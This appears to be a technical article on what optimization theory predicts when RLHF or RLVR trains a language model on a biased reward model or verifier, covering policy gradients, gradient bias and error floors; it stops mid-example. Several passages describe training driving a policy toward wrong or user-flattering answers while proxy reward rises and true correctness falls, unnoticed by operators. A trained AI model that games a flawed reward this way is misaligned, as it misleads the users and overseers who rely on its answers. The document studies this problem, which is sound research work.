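# What optimization theory predicts when a learned reward signal stays biased

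## Gradient training on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers, a scoring program gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), works the same way but scores answers with an automatic check, such as a comparison with an answer key. Both methods use the score because the designers cannot judge by hand whether every answer in a training run is helpful, honest or correct. The score is sometimes wrong, and many of its errors recur whenever a certain kind of answer comes up. Part of optimization theory studies where step-by-step procedures like these end up when the directions they follow are consistently wrong.

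### Gradient descent

An objective is a function that turns a setting of the parameters into a single number, which training then tries to lower or raise. When lower is better, the usual word is loss. The gradient ∇f collects the derivatives of f with respect to each parameter and points in the direction in which f rises fastest; with one parameter it is the ordinary derivative. Gradient descent takes repeated steps the other way,

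θ ← θ − α∇f(θ),

where the step size α (practitioners say "learning rate") controls how far each step goes.

Take a loss with one parameter, the average squared distance from two data points, 1 and 5:

f(θ) = ½(θ − 1)² + ½(θ − 5)².

The loss θ² − 6θ + 13 has derivative 2θ − 6. At θ = 0 the derivative is −6, so a gradient descent step with step size α = 0.1 moves θ to 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss drops from 13 to 9.76. The next step moves θ to 1.08. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to θ = 3, where the loss is lowest. With α = 1, the same procedure alternates between 0 and 6 forever.

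At θ = 3 the derivative is zero and the updates stop. A parameter setting with zero gradient is a stationary point, which need not be an optimum. For example, the function θ³ is flat at θ = 0 but has lower values everywhere to the left. Gradient descent that starts at θ = 1 and takes small steps approaches 0 but never passes it.

Real training sets are too large to compute the exact gradient at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random sample. In the example, SGD picks one of the two data points by coin flip and follows the slope of that point's squared distance. At θ = 0 this slope is −2 for the point 1 and −10 for the point 5, and their average is −6, the exact gradient. With α = 0.1 the parameter ends up scattered around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.67. With α = 0.01 the standard deviation is about 0.2, because small steps average over many draws.

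Now suppose someone recorded the 5 as a 7. Smaller steps still shrink the scatter, but it shrinks around 4.

Language-model training uses small steps. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the open model OLMo 2 had a peak step size of 3 × 10⁻⁴ while it learned to predict text, and 1 × 10⁻⁵ when its developers fine-tuned it on example answers. Theorists often idealize training as gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, where the jumps become a smooth path with velocity equal to the gradient (or its negative, for a loss).

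### Policies and the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the object with the parameters is a policy: a probability distribution π(y) over outputs y, or π(y | x) when it depends on a prompt x. The usual way to build one is to give each output a real number, its logit θ_y, and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ exp(θ_y′),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. A language model applies softmax once per token (a word or a piece of one). A neural network computes the logits from the prompt and the text so far, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Proofs often use a simpler object, the tabular policy, in which every complete answer has a logit of its own. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher*, use it for some of their results and the full token-by-token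 form for others.

The objective is the expected reward, V = E[r(y)] = Σ π(y) r(y). Training climbs V, which is the same as descending the loss −V. The sum has one term for every possible answer, far too many to compute, and a short piece of calculus gets around this. Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), the gradient Σ r(y)∇π(y) equals Σ π(y) r(y)∇log π(y), or

∇V = E[r(y)∇log π(y)].

This is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling answers from the policy, scoring them, and averaging r(y)∇log π(y). The factor ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely, and the reward r(y) scales the step in that direction.

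Consider a policy with two outputs, A and B. Fix B's logit at zero and call A's logit θ, so that π(A) = e^θ/(e^θ + 1). At θ = 0 each output has probability ½. The derivative of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) = ½, and that of log π(B) is −π(A) = −½. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the policy gradient is

½ · 1 · ½ + ½ · 0 · (−½) = ¼.

A step of size 1 raises θ to 0.25 and the probability of A from 50% to about 56%. For general rewards, the same calculation gives a gradient of π(A)π(B)(r(A) − r(B)). The gradient depends on the rewards only through their difference, and it approaches zero as the probability of either output approaches 1.

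A single sampled answer gives a poor estimate of the gradient here, ½ if the draw is A and 0 if it is B. Subtracting the average reward, ½, from each answer's reward before multiplying by ∇log π(y) fixes this. A then contributes ½ · ½ = ¼, and B contributes (−½)(−½) = ¼, so both draws give the exact gradient. The subtracted number, called a baseline, leaves the expected gradient unchanged because ∇log π(y) averages to zero under the policy, and it can greatly reduce the noise.

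The standard algorithms build on this formula. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic choice for RLHF, clips the ratio of new to old probabilities so that no single update moves the policy far, and trains a second network to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), popular for reasoning tasks, drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers in a group of eight pass a check, each gets a weight of about +1.73 and the six that fail get about −0.58. If all eight get the same score, their weights are zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

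### Reward models and verifiers

None of these formulas depends on where r comes from. The true reward, r_G, is the one the designers intend, and its expected value under a given policy is V_G. Training uses a proxy reward, r_P, with expected value V_P. The reward error Δ is r_P minus r_G for a given output.

In RLHF the proxy is a reward model, a neural network that predicts human preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that they choose answer y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 73% when y₁'s reward is higher by 1. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and use SGD to lower the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs. *Reinforcement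 Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that such data can identify only differences in reward. This is harmless for a policy gradient, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the gradient.

More data makes the fit more precise but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The fitted model then gives the longer answer an advantage of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and a million more comparisons from the same annotators would only reduce the uncertainty around that value.

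RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, usually a program that returns 1 or 0. For mathematics, the verifier extracts the final answer, standardizes the notation and checks whether the result is equivalent to a reference answer. For code, it runs the model's code against tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors. They also treat language models that judge a response against a reference as verifiers, and they note the growing use of judges that grade open-ended answers against a rubric.

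Current training runs mix these signals. Lambert describes the recipe of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose documentation became a template for others in 2025, as a long stage of RLVR on reasoning problems, followed by supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs and a final reinforcement learning stage that combines verifiable rewards with preference reward models. In several 2026 recipes, developers first train separate specialists, with heavy use of reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one model. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. The reinforcement learning in these recipes still optimizes a proxy.

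### Errors that repeat

The best-known flaw of reward models is that they favor longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces this bias to the preference data, where longer responses are over-represented among the answers that annotators chose. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured the bias in five open reward models. In the oldest, built on the DeBERTa network, the rank correlation between score and length on a standard benchmark was 0.61. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the bias, instead gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy. So the direction of an error can depend on the reward model, and trying to fix a known flaw may not remove it.

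Fein and colleagues also tested for agreement with the user. They kept only questions that a reward model got right without a hint, then added a wrong answer to the user's message as a suggestion. The response that agreed with the wrong suggestion won in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

Rule-based verifiers tend to fail by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran widely used checkers on model-written solutions to problems from four mathematics training sets. Answers that passed were almost always correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, typically because the format differed from the reference. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, fed four checkers rewritten versions of correct answers and found that some of them rejected an answer just because it ended with a full stop.

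Xin's audit also includes a very clear example of a repeating error. One checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. An average error rate would be nearly useless for describing this checker, because its verdict on any given answer is fully predictable. Sampling more answers to the same problem cannot help either, because the wrong answer is rewarded every time it appears.

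The effect of such an error on training depends on its size, as the two-output policy shows. Let A be the right answer, with a true reward of 1, and B the wrong one, with a true reward of 0, and let the proxy score A correctly. If the proxy overrates B by 0.5 every time, the policy gradient at the start is ¼ · (1 − 0.5) = 0.125. This is half the correct size but has the right sign, so training still ends at A, only more slowly. If the proxy overrates B by 1.2, the gradient is ¼ · (1 − 1.2) = −0.05, and the policy moves to B instead. The expected proxy reward V_P then climbs from 1.1 towards 1.2, which looks like modest progress, while the expected true reward V_G falls from 0.5 towards 0.

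Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, characterize when reward rises while correctness falls under gradient flow with a fixed verifier. They also show that what operators can observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect the errors the verifier accepts, so waiting for the reward curve to look wrong is a weak safeguard.

With two outputs and one parameter, it is easy to see where training ends. A language model has a vast number of possible answers that share parameters, so training it towards one answer also changes the probabilities of others. The learned reward has large errors on some answers and none on others, and the answers being scored change as the policy changes. This makes it harder to determine where training ends when the reward errs the same way every time, and how large the regret is. Regret is the gap between the true reward of the best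 policy and that of the trained policy.

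## How a reward error becomes a gradient bias

Theorems about optimization with inexact gradients start from the error in the gradient, but an audit of a reward model measures errors in the reward. A short formula relates the two. It shows that a large reward error can leave the gradient unchanged, while a small one can change its direction.

### Noise and bias

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, write a gradient estimate as

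g(θ) = ∇f(θ) + b(θ) + n(θ).

The noise n changes with every random draw and averages to zero. The bias b is the average estimate minus the correct slope. In the earlier example with data points 1 and 5, the correct slope is 2θ − 6. If someone records the 5 as a 7, each SGD step uses either 2(θ − 1) or 2(θ − 7), with equal probability. These average to 2θ − 8, so the bias is −2 at every θ and the noise is +6 or −6.

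Smaller steps reduce the effect of the noise but not of the bias. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. Ignoring the true gradient, the bias shifts θ by 2 over either ten steps of size 0.1 or a thousand of size 0.001. With noise of standard deviation 6 at each step, the random part of the shift has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 6 × √10 ≈ 1.9 for the ten large steps and 0.001 × 6 × √1000 ≈ 0.19 for the thousand small ones. Larger samples at each step also reduce the noise and leave the bias unchanged.

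A bias can still fade for other reasons. Tadić and Doucet (2017), in *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, study runs whose step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. They write η for the size of the bias in the long run (formally, the limit superior of ‖b‖) and call an estimator unbiased if its bias tends to zero. If someone gradually corrects the mistaken 7, so that the bias after n steps is −2/n, the bias vanishes and θ ends at 3. If nobody corrects it, the bias persists, with η = 2. One of their applications is a policy-gradient estimator that gives an action taken i steps ago a weight of λ^i. Unlike a frozen reward model, this estimator has a setting that an engineer can use to reduce its bias, which is of order 1 − λ. Moving λ closer to 1 reduces the bias but adds noise.

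It also matters whether the bias shrinks along with the true gradient. Ajalloeian and Stich assume a bound with two parts,

‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ².

The misrecorded data point causes a purely absolute bias, with m = 0 and ζ = 2. Top-k compression, which saves bandwidth between machines by sending only the k largest entries of the gradient, causes a purely relative bias. With k = 1, the gradient (3, 1) becomes (3, 0), so the bias is (0, −1). For d parameters, m is at most (d − k)/d, and ζ is zero because compressing a zero gradient changes nothing. Ajalloeian and Stich prove that SGD can still reach a stationary point when ζ = 0 and m < 1, whereas an absolute bias leaves an error floor.

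GRPO has a mild relative bias. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and that mean includes the answer's own reward. In a group of eight, this shrinks the expected gradient to seven eighths of its proper size, ignoring the division by the standard deviation. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) traces this kind of multiplicative bias to normalizing by the sample size and notes that a slightly higher learning rate compensates for it.

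### The formula for the bias

A policy trained on a proxy follows estimates of ∇V_P, while the designers want it to follow ∇V_G. Since r_P = r_G + Δ, the two objectives differ by E[Δ], and therefore

b = ∇V_P − ∇V_G = ∇E[Δ] = E[Δ(y)∇log π(y)].

The last step is the same one that gave the policy gradient, with Δ in place of r. It is valid only if Δ is a fixed function of the output. If the scorer is random, like an annotator who flips one label in ten, the average error on y replaces Δ(y), and deviations from that average add to the noise.

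In the two-output example, where the proxy overrates the wrong answer B by 0.5, the formula gives b = ½ · 0.5 · (−½) = −0.125 at the start, which matches the gap between the true and proxy gradients computed earlier. In general, overrating B by δ gives b = −δ∇V_G, a purely relative bias with m = δ². Training goes the wrong way once m exceeds 1, which is why an error of 0.5 (m = 0.25) only slowed it and an error of 1.2 (m = 1.44) reversed it. With more outputs, the bias is rarely parallel to the true gradient.

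Statisticians call the vector ∇log π(y) the score of y (no relation to the scores that reward models give). If the reward error never exceeds ε in size, then

‖b‖ ≤ E[|Δ| ‖∇log π‖] ≤ ε · max ‖∇log π‖.

For a tabular policy, the score norm is at most √2. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme* (Karimi, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) also covers linear softmax policies, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. If no feature vector is longer than B, the score norm is at most 2B, because the score is the difference between an output's features and the policy's average features. For a language model, the score of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the worst-case norm can grow with the answer's length, and the bound can be very loose.

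The bound is also loose because it ignores cancellation. A constant added to every reward leaves the policy gradient unchanged, so a reward model that adds 100 points to every answer has an enormous error and causes no bias at all. One that adds half a point only to flattering answers causes some. Subtracting the average error from Δ leaves b unchanged, so

‖b‖ ≤ (standard deviation of Δ) × (root-mean-square score norm),

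with both quantities taken over the policy's own outputs. What counts is how much the error varies among the answers that the policy currently writes. An error that depends only on length does nothing on a prompt where all of the policy's answers are equally long.

The size of the gradient bias also doesn't measure the damage it does. When the proxy overrates B by 1.2, the bias is −1.2π(A)π(B), which fades to zero as the policy settles on the wrong answer. The reward error is permanent, but the gradient bias counts as vanishing, and the true gradient fades along with it. Tadić and Doucet's results don't rule this out because they only cover runs whose parameters stay in a bounded region, and here θ goes to minus infinity.

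### Two readings of one run

The same updates have two correct descriptions. They are unbiased ascent on V_P, because the average of r_P∇log π is exactly ∇V_P. They are also biased ascent on V_G. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use both: they model training as exact gradient flow on V_P and judge the result by V_G. Along such a path the two values change at the rates

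dV_P/dt = ‖∇V_P‖²,  dV_G/dt = ‖∇V_G‖² + ⟨∇V_G, b⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product.

The unbiased reading is useful for predicting where the run goes. All the results for ordinary gradient ascent apply, and the only input is r_P, which the developers have. But this reading gives no information about V_G. With only a bound on b, the biased reading can be used to determine whether the true reward rises and how far from the intended optimum the run may stop. V_G must rise as long as the bias is smaller than the true gradient. Moya and colleagues characterize a pattern in which the learned reward rises while correctness falls, which requires the bias to be larger than the true gradient and point against it.

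The biased reading gives a less precise prediction because it has to cover every bias up to the given size. If we know that the 5 became a 7, we can compute that θ ends at 4, but if we know only that |b| ≤ 2, we can conclude only that the run stops where |2θ − 6| ≤ 2, which means θ is between 2 and 4.

The rate at which V_G rises at a given moment can also be a misleading measure of how a reward error affects the whole run. Suppose a tabular policy has a bad, a middling and a best answer, with true rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 and probabilities 50%, 40% and 10%. Under the true reward, V_G initially rises at a rate of 0.034, mostly because the middling answer gains probability. If the proxy wrongly scores the middling answer 0, V_G initially rises at only 0.011, but the best answer gains probability about 15% faster and the middling one starts to lose it. Shang and colleagues prove that a likely,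 middling answer can stall policy gradient for an arbitrarily long time, so an error that slows the rise in V_G at first can speed up the run as a whole.

### Biases with and without an objective

Since b = ∇E[Δ], the bias from a fixed reward error is itself the gradient of a function, which limits what it can do. Under gradient flow V_P never falls, so the policy can't travel in a circle, however bad the reward is. A bias that isn't a gradient might push it around one. For example, the field (−θ₂, θ₁) always points along a circle around the origin. It isn't a gradient, because a smooth field with two components is a gradient only if the derivative of the first component with respect to θ₂ equals that of the second with respect to θ₁, and here they are −1 and 1.

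Several other errors in reinforcement learning fail this test, including shortened horizons. Many tasks have a sequence of steps, and at each step the policy sees a state, picks an action and collects a reward. Algorithms often shorten the horizon by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The gradient of this discounted total also weights the update at step t by γ^t, but implementations tend to omit this second weight. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found it missing from all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library.

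Their counterexample has two states. Action a₁ in the first state leads to the second, a₁ in the second state earns a reward of 1, and any other choice ends the episode with nothing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of a₁ in the two states, each with its own logit, and let primes mark derivatives. Without the outer weight, the average update is

(γp₁′p₂, p₁p₂′).

The cross-derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′. They differ for every γ < 1, so this update is not the gradient of any objective.

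In a second example, exact updates drive the policy to a total reward of −99 when +99 is available, and also to the worst discounted reward. The example has a single parameter, and a continuous update in one parameter is always the gradient of some function, so an update can have an objective and still lead to a very bad policy. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update without the outer weight as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward. Nota and Thomas point out that leaving out the weight changes nothing in one-step episodes, so none of this affects a language model that gets one reward for a complete answer.

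An inaccurate critic causes a similar problem. A critic is a learned estimate of the future reward from each action. Its errors matter when it replaces the rewards, but cancel on average when it serves only as a baseline. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) separates two ways of using a critic. An algorithm can put the critic into the objective and then differentiate, which gives the gradient of a wrong objective as long as the critic stays fixed. More commonly, the algorithm puts the critic into the finished policy-gradient formula. In the two-state task with γ = 1, a critic with fixed values q₁ and q₂ for action a₁ (and zero for the alternative) then gives the update (q₁p₁′, q₂p₁p₂′). Its cross-derivatives are 0 and q₂p₁′p₂′, so the update is not the gradient of any objective. A perfect critic would have q₁ = p₂ and q₂ = 1,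 and the update would become the gradient of p₁p₂.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any sampled gradient above a threshold, also biases the average. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) explains that the average of clipped gradients differs from the clipped average in both length and direction. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the sampled slope is x + 2 half the time and x otherwise, so the true slope is x + 1 and the optimum is −1. If the threshold is the median slope, clipping turns both slopes into x for any positive x. A run that starts at a positive value and takes suitably small steps settles at 0, where the true slope is 1.

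Clipped gradients are the gradients of an objective for some losses but not others. In linear regression with squared error, they are the gradients of the Huber loss, which grows linearly instead of quadratically for large errors, according to *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024). *When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) finds that clipped gradients are not the gradients of any objective unless the original gradient is an eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives wherever clipping is active. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves that, with bounded noise and a large enough clipping threshold, the average clipped gradient still points downhill.

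PPO and GRPO clip the ratio of new to old probabilities. When answers come from a slightly outdated policy, the correct weight for each answer is the ratio for the whole answer, which can grow or shrink exponentially with length. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the more stable substitutes for this weight as biased approximations of the policy gradient. A real training run therefore adds biases from the algorithm to the bias from the reward, and only the reward bias is sure to be the gradient of some objective.

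### Hard cases

Suppose the reward model is wrong only about answers that the policy never produces. If their probability is exactly zero and stays there, they contribute nothing to b. A softmax policy gives every answer some probability, though, so the contribution is tiny instead of zero. Shang and colleagues bound its effect for linear softmax policies. Let T be the training time, B the largest feature length and D the largest reward error on the affected answers. If those answers start with a total probability of at most

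2ε / (D exp(10B²T)),

then training on the proxy and training on the true reward yield policies within total variation distance ε of each other up to time T. (Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of answers.) With B = 1, D = 2 and ε = 0.01, the allowed probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for T = 1 and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for T = 2. So the guarantee weakens very quickly as training goes on.

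In the two-output example, a reward error takes effect much more slowly when the overrated output starts out rare. When the proxy overrates B by 1.2 and B starts at 50%, gradient flow takes about 540 units of time to raise it to 99%. If B starts at one in a million, it needs about five million units just to reach 50%. A run of ordinary length would not reveal the error in the second case, even though gradient flow eventually converges to B, the wrong output, in both.

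An error can also change in two ways as the policy changes. In the first, the reward model may stay fixed while the policy moves towards answers that the model scores inaccurately. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a reward model that fits the initial policy's answers as well as its form allows. As the policy shifts, that fit stops being the best one, and even unlimited preference data and training need not lead to the optimal policy. The formula for b still applies, because Δ is a fixed function and only the probabilities in the average change.

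If the reward itself depends on the policy's parameters, for example because a model grades its own answers, the gradient of the expected reward has a second term for the change in the reward. *REAL* (2026), a method for training language models as judges, has such a reward. The standard policy gradient leaves this term out. Its bias relative to V_G is still E[Δ∇log π], but this no longer equals ∇E[Δ].

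The bias may then not be the gradient of any objective. Take two prompts with two possible answers each, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the right answers, each controlled by its own parameter. If the reward overrates the right answer to the first prompt by p₂ and makes no other error, the bias is proportional to (p₂p₁′, 0), whose cross-derivatives are unequal. Developers who keep retraining a reward model on the policy's latest answers can also make the reward error depend on the policy in this way.

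Potential-based reward shaping is the opposite case, a reward error that can be large at every step and still do no harm. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, credit the idea to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, and what remains after T steps is

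γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the trajectory never ends, Φ is bounded and γ < 1, the discounted shaping terms sum to −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts the objective by a constant, −E[Φ(s₀)], as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) finds. The gradient bias is therefore zero. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so shaping also preserves the full ranking of policies, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

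For example, let γ = 0.9 and let a trajectory pass from a state with potential 0 through one with potential 10 to a final state with potential 0. The shaping term adds 9 to the first reward and −10 to the second. Discounting reduces the −10 to −9, so the shaping terms sum to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a loop may earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

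Ng, Harada and Russell showed that potential-based terms are the only additive reward terms guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies whatever the transition dynamics. If the potential also depends on the action, the learned action values need a correction, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025).

In finite episodes, the leftover γ^TΦ(s_T) can also bias the gradient, because it can depend on what the policy did. Suppose a developer rewards each token in a language model's answer by how much it raises some estimate Φ of the answer's quality, with γ = 1. Over an episode that ends with the finished answer, the bonuses add up to Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt). They are harmless only if Φ has the same value for every finished answer to a given prompt. Otherwise, the variation in Φ across finished answers biases the gradient like any other reward error.

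## The error floor of biased gradient descent

Often the exact bias b of a gradient is unknown, but its size can be bounded. Ajalloeian and Stich prove how far training gets given only the bound ‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ², where f is the loss and m < 1. Their theorems guarantee progress only down to an error floor that depends on m, ζ and the shape of f. For a policy, f is −V_G.

### The descent lemma

The proof needs f to be L-smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. It follows that, for any two parameter settings θ and θ′,

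f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) + ⟨∇f(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ + (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The first two terms on the right are a linear prediction of the loss from θ, and the last term bounds how far curvature can raise the loss above that prediction.

Now let θ′ be the result of one SGD step, θ − αg, with g = ∇f + b + n. Averaging over the noise removes n from the inner product, since n has mean zero. In the squared term the noise leaves behind its variance, which we take to be at most σ²:

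E f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) − α⟨∇f, ∇f + b⟩ + (α²L/2)(‖∇f + b‖² + σ²).

If α ≤ 1/L, then α²L ≤ α, so we can replace α²L/2 in front of ‖∇f + b‖² by α/2. The terms with the bias then collapse, because

−2⟨∇f, ∇f + b⟩ + ‖∇f + b‖² = ‖b‖² − ‖∇f‖².

Inserting the bound on ‖b‖² gives the modified descent lemma:

E f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) − (α/2)(1 − m)‖∇f‖² + (α/2)ζ² + (α²L/2)σ².

Ajalloeian and Stich also allow the noise to grow with the gradient, which requires smaller steps. When m, ζ and σ are all zero, the lemma reduces to the standard one for exact gradient descent.

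Halving the step size α halves both the progress per step and the error that the absolute bias adds, but it quarters the error that noise adds.

### From one step to a floor

To get a statement about a whole run, move the gradient term to the left, add up the inequality over T steps and divide by T. The losses in the middle cancel. Writing F₀ for the initial excess loss f(θ₀) − f*, where f* is the lowest possible loss,

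average of E‖∇f‖² ≤ 2F₀/(α(1 − m)T) + αLσ²/(1 − m) + ζ²/(1 − m).

A longer run shrinks the first term and a smaller step shrinks the second. Neither affects the third, so ζ²/(1 − m) is the floor on the average squared gradient. The average is over all the steps, so the squared gradient at the final parameters could be larger than the average.

A small gradient need not mean a low loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*), closes this gap by requiring the loss to be steep wherever it is far from optimal (policies often fail to meet it, for reasons that need their own discussion). Under the PL condition, the descent lemma turns into a recursion for the expected excess loss F:

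F_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αμ(1 − m))F_t + (α/2)ζ² + (α²L/2)σ².

Each step removes a fixed fraction of the excess and adds a fixed amount. The two balance when the excess equals

ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) + αLσ²/(2μ(1 − m)).

The first part is the floor on the loss, and the second is the noise term that smaller steps remove. This result applies to the final parameters.

The example with the 5 misrecorded as a 7 has μ = L = 2, m = 0, ζ = 2 and σ = 6. The error floor is 4/4 = 1, and the noise term is 18α, which is 1.8 for a step size of 0.1 and 0.18 for 0.01. The average parameter ends at 4, where the loss is 5 instead of the minimum of 4, so the bias raises the loss by 1, exactly the theorem's bound. The noise raises the loss by about half of the noise term.

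Ajalloeian and Stich tested the error floor on a least-squares problem with ten parameters. They kept the step size at 0.01, added a constant bias of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient, and ran each case with and without noise. The 0.001 bias made a visible difference only without noise. In practice, noise can hide a small persistent bias until someone lowers the step size.

For a tabular policy whose reward errors never exceed ε, the score norm is at most √2, so ζ ≤ √2ε and the floor on the average squared gradient of V_G is 2ε². This bound can be very pessimistic. For example, with two answers whose true rewards are 1 and 0 and a logit for each, the squared gradient of V_G peaks at 0.125, when both answers have probability ½. If ε = 0.25, the floor is also 0.125, so the theorem guarantees nothing. But the proxy still scores the right answer at least 0.5 higher than the wrong one, so training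 on it ends at the right answer.

### Steep and flat losses

The simplest case in which the floor is exact is f(x) = μx²/2 with a constant bias b and no noise. The update is x ← x − α(μx + b), or equivalently

x + b/μ ← (1 − αμ)(x + b/μ).

For any step size below 2/μ, the distance to −b/μ shrinks by the same factor at each step. Gradient descent therefore converges to x = −b/μ, where the excess loss is μ(b/μ)²/2 = b²/(2μ). This is the error floor for m = 0 and ζ = |b|.

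Suppose the gradient bias is b = 0.1. If the loss has high curvature, μ = 10, the run ends 0.01 away from the optimum and the excess loss is 0.0005. If the curvature is low, μ = 0.01, the run ends 10 away and the excess loss is 0.5, a thousand times as much. The true gradient at the end has size 0.1 in both cases, because a run without noise can stop only where ∇f = −b. So we can't infer the excess loss from the size of the final gradient unless we also know the curvature.

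Suppose x measures how much longer an answer is than the ideal length, and the reward model adds a small constant bonus for each extra word. The policy pads its answers until the annoyance from another word equals the bonus. This happens early if users strongly dislike padding, so the bonus does little harm, but if they mind it only slightly, the policy pads more and the total harm is larger.

With several parameters, the direction of the bias also matters. If the loss has curvature 10 along one axis and 0.01 along the other, a bias of 0.1 leaves the loss 0.0005 above its minimum when it lies along the first axis and 0.5 above when it lies along the second. The theorem's bound depends only on the length of b and the smallest curvature, so it gives the larger value whichever way the bias points.

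But the drift along flat directions is slow. With α = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, a run that starts at the optimum has moved only to about −0.95 after 100 steps, less than a tenth of the way to −10. With a good starting point, stopping early can therefore leave the loss well below the floor that limits long runs.

### Relative bias only slows the descent

If ζ = 0, the bias is always shorter than the true gradient and fades along with it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

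⟨∇f, ∇f + b⟩ ≥ (1 − √m)‖∇f‖²,

so the average step always has a component in the right direction. Under the PL condition and without noise, the excess loss shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − αμ(1 − m) per step, all the way to zero. The number of steps in the guarantee grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m), or by 1/(1 − m)² when noise dominates.

For top-k compression that keeps 1% of the gradient's entries, m can be as large as 0.99, which makes the first factor 100. Results in practice can be better than this suggests. Ajalloeian and Stich trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 dataset with this much compression. When they kept the largest 1% of entries, the training error still fell to the level of ordinary SGD, but it took longer. Keeping a random 1% was much slower. These runs used momentum, which their theorems don't cover.

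### The floor is tight

Could a better proof lower the floor? With only m and ζ to go on, no. Ajalloeian and Stich construct a bias that uses up its whole allowance at every point. It always has the same direction, and its length is

√(ζ² + m‖∇f‖²).

A run without noise stops where the true gradient and the bias cancel. There ‖∇f‖² = ζ² + m‖∇f‖², so ‖∇f‖² = ζ²/(1 − m), which is exactly the floor. With ζ = 1 and m = 0.75, the gradient at the stopping point has length 2, twice the absolute part of the bias. If f is the quadratic μx²/2, the excess loss there is ‖∇f‖²/(2μ), so the same construction also reaches the floor on the loss.

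A real bias may do much less damage than this worst case, but getting a lower floor requires knowing more about the bias, such as its direction or how quickly it fades near the end of the run.

### A bias that sends the parameters to infinity

Without the PL condition, the floor on the gradient still holds, but the loss can grow forever. Ajalloeian and Stich show this with a version of the Huber loss,

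h(x) = ½x² + ½ for |x| ≤ 1, and h(x) = |x| otherwise.

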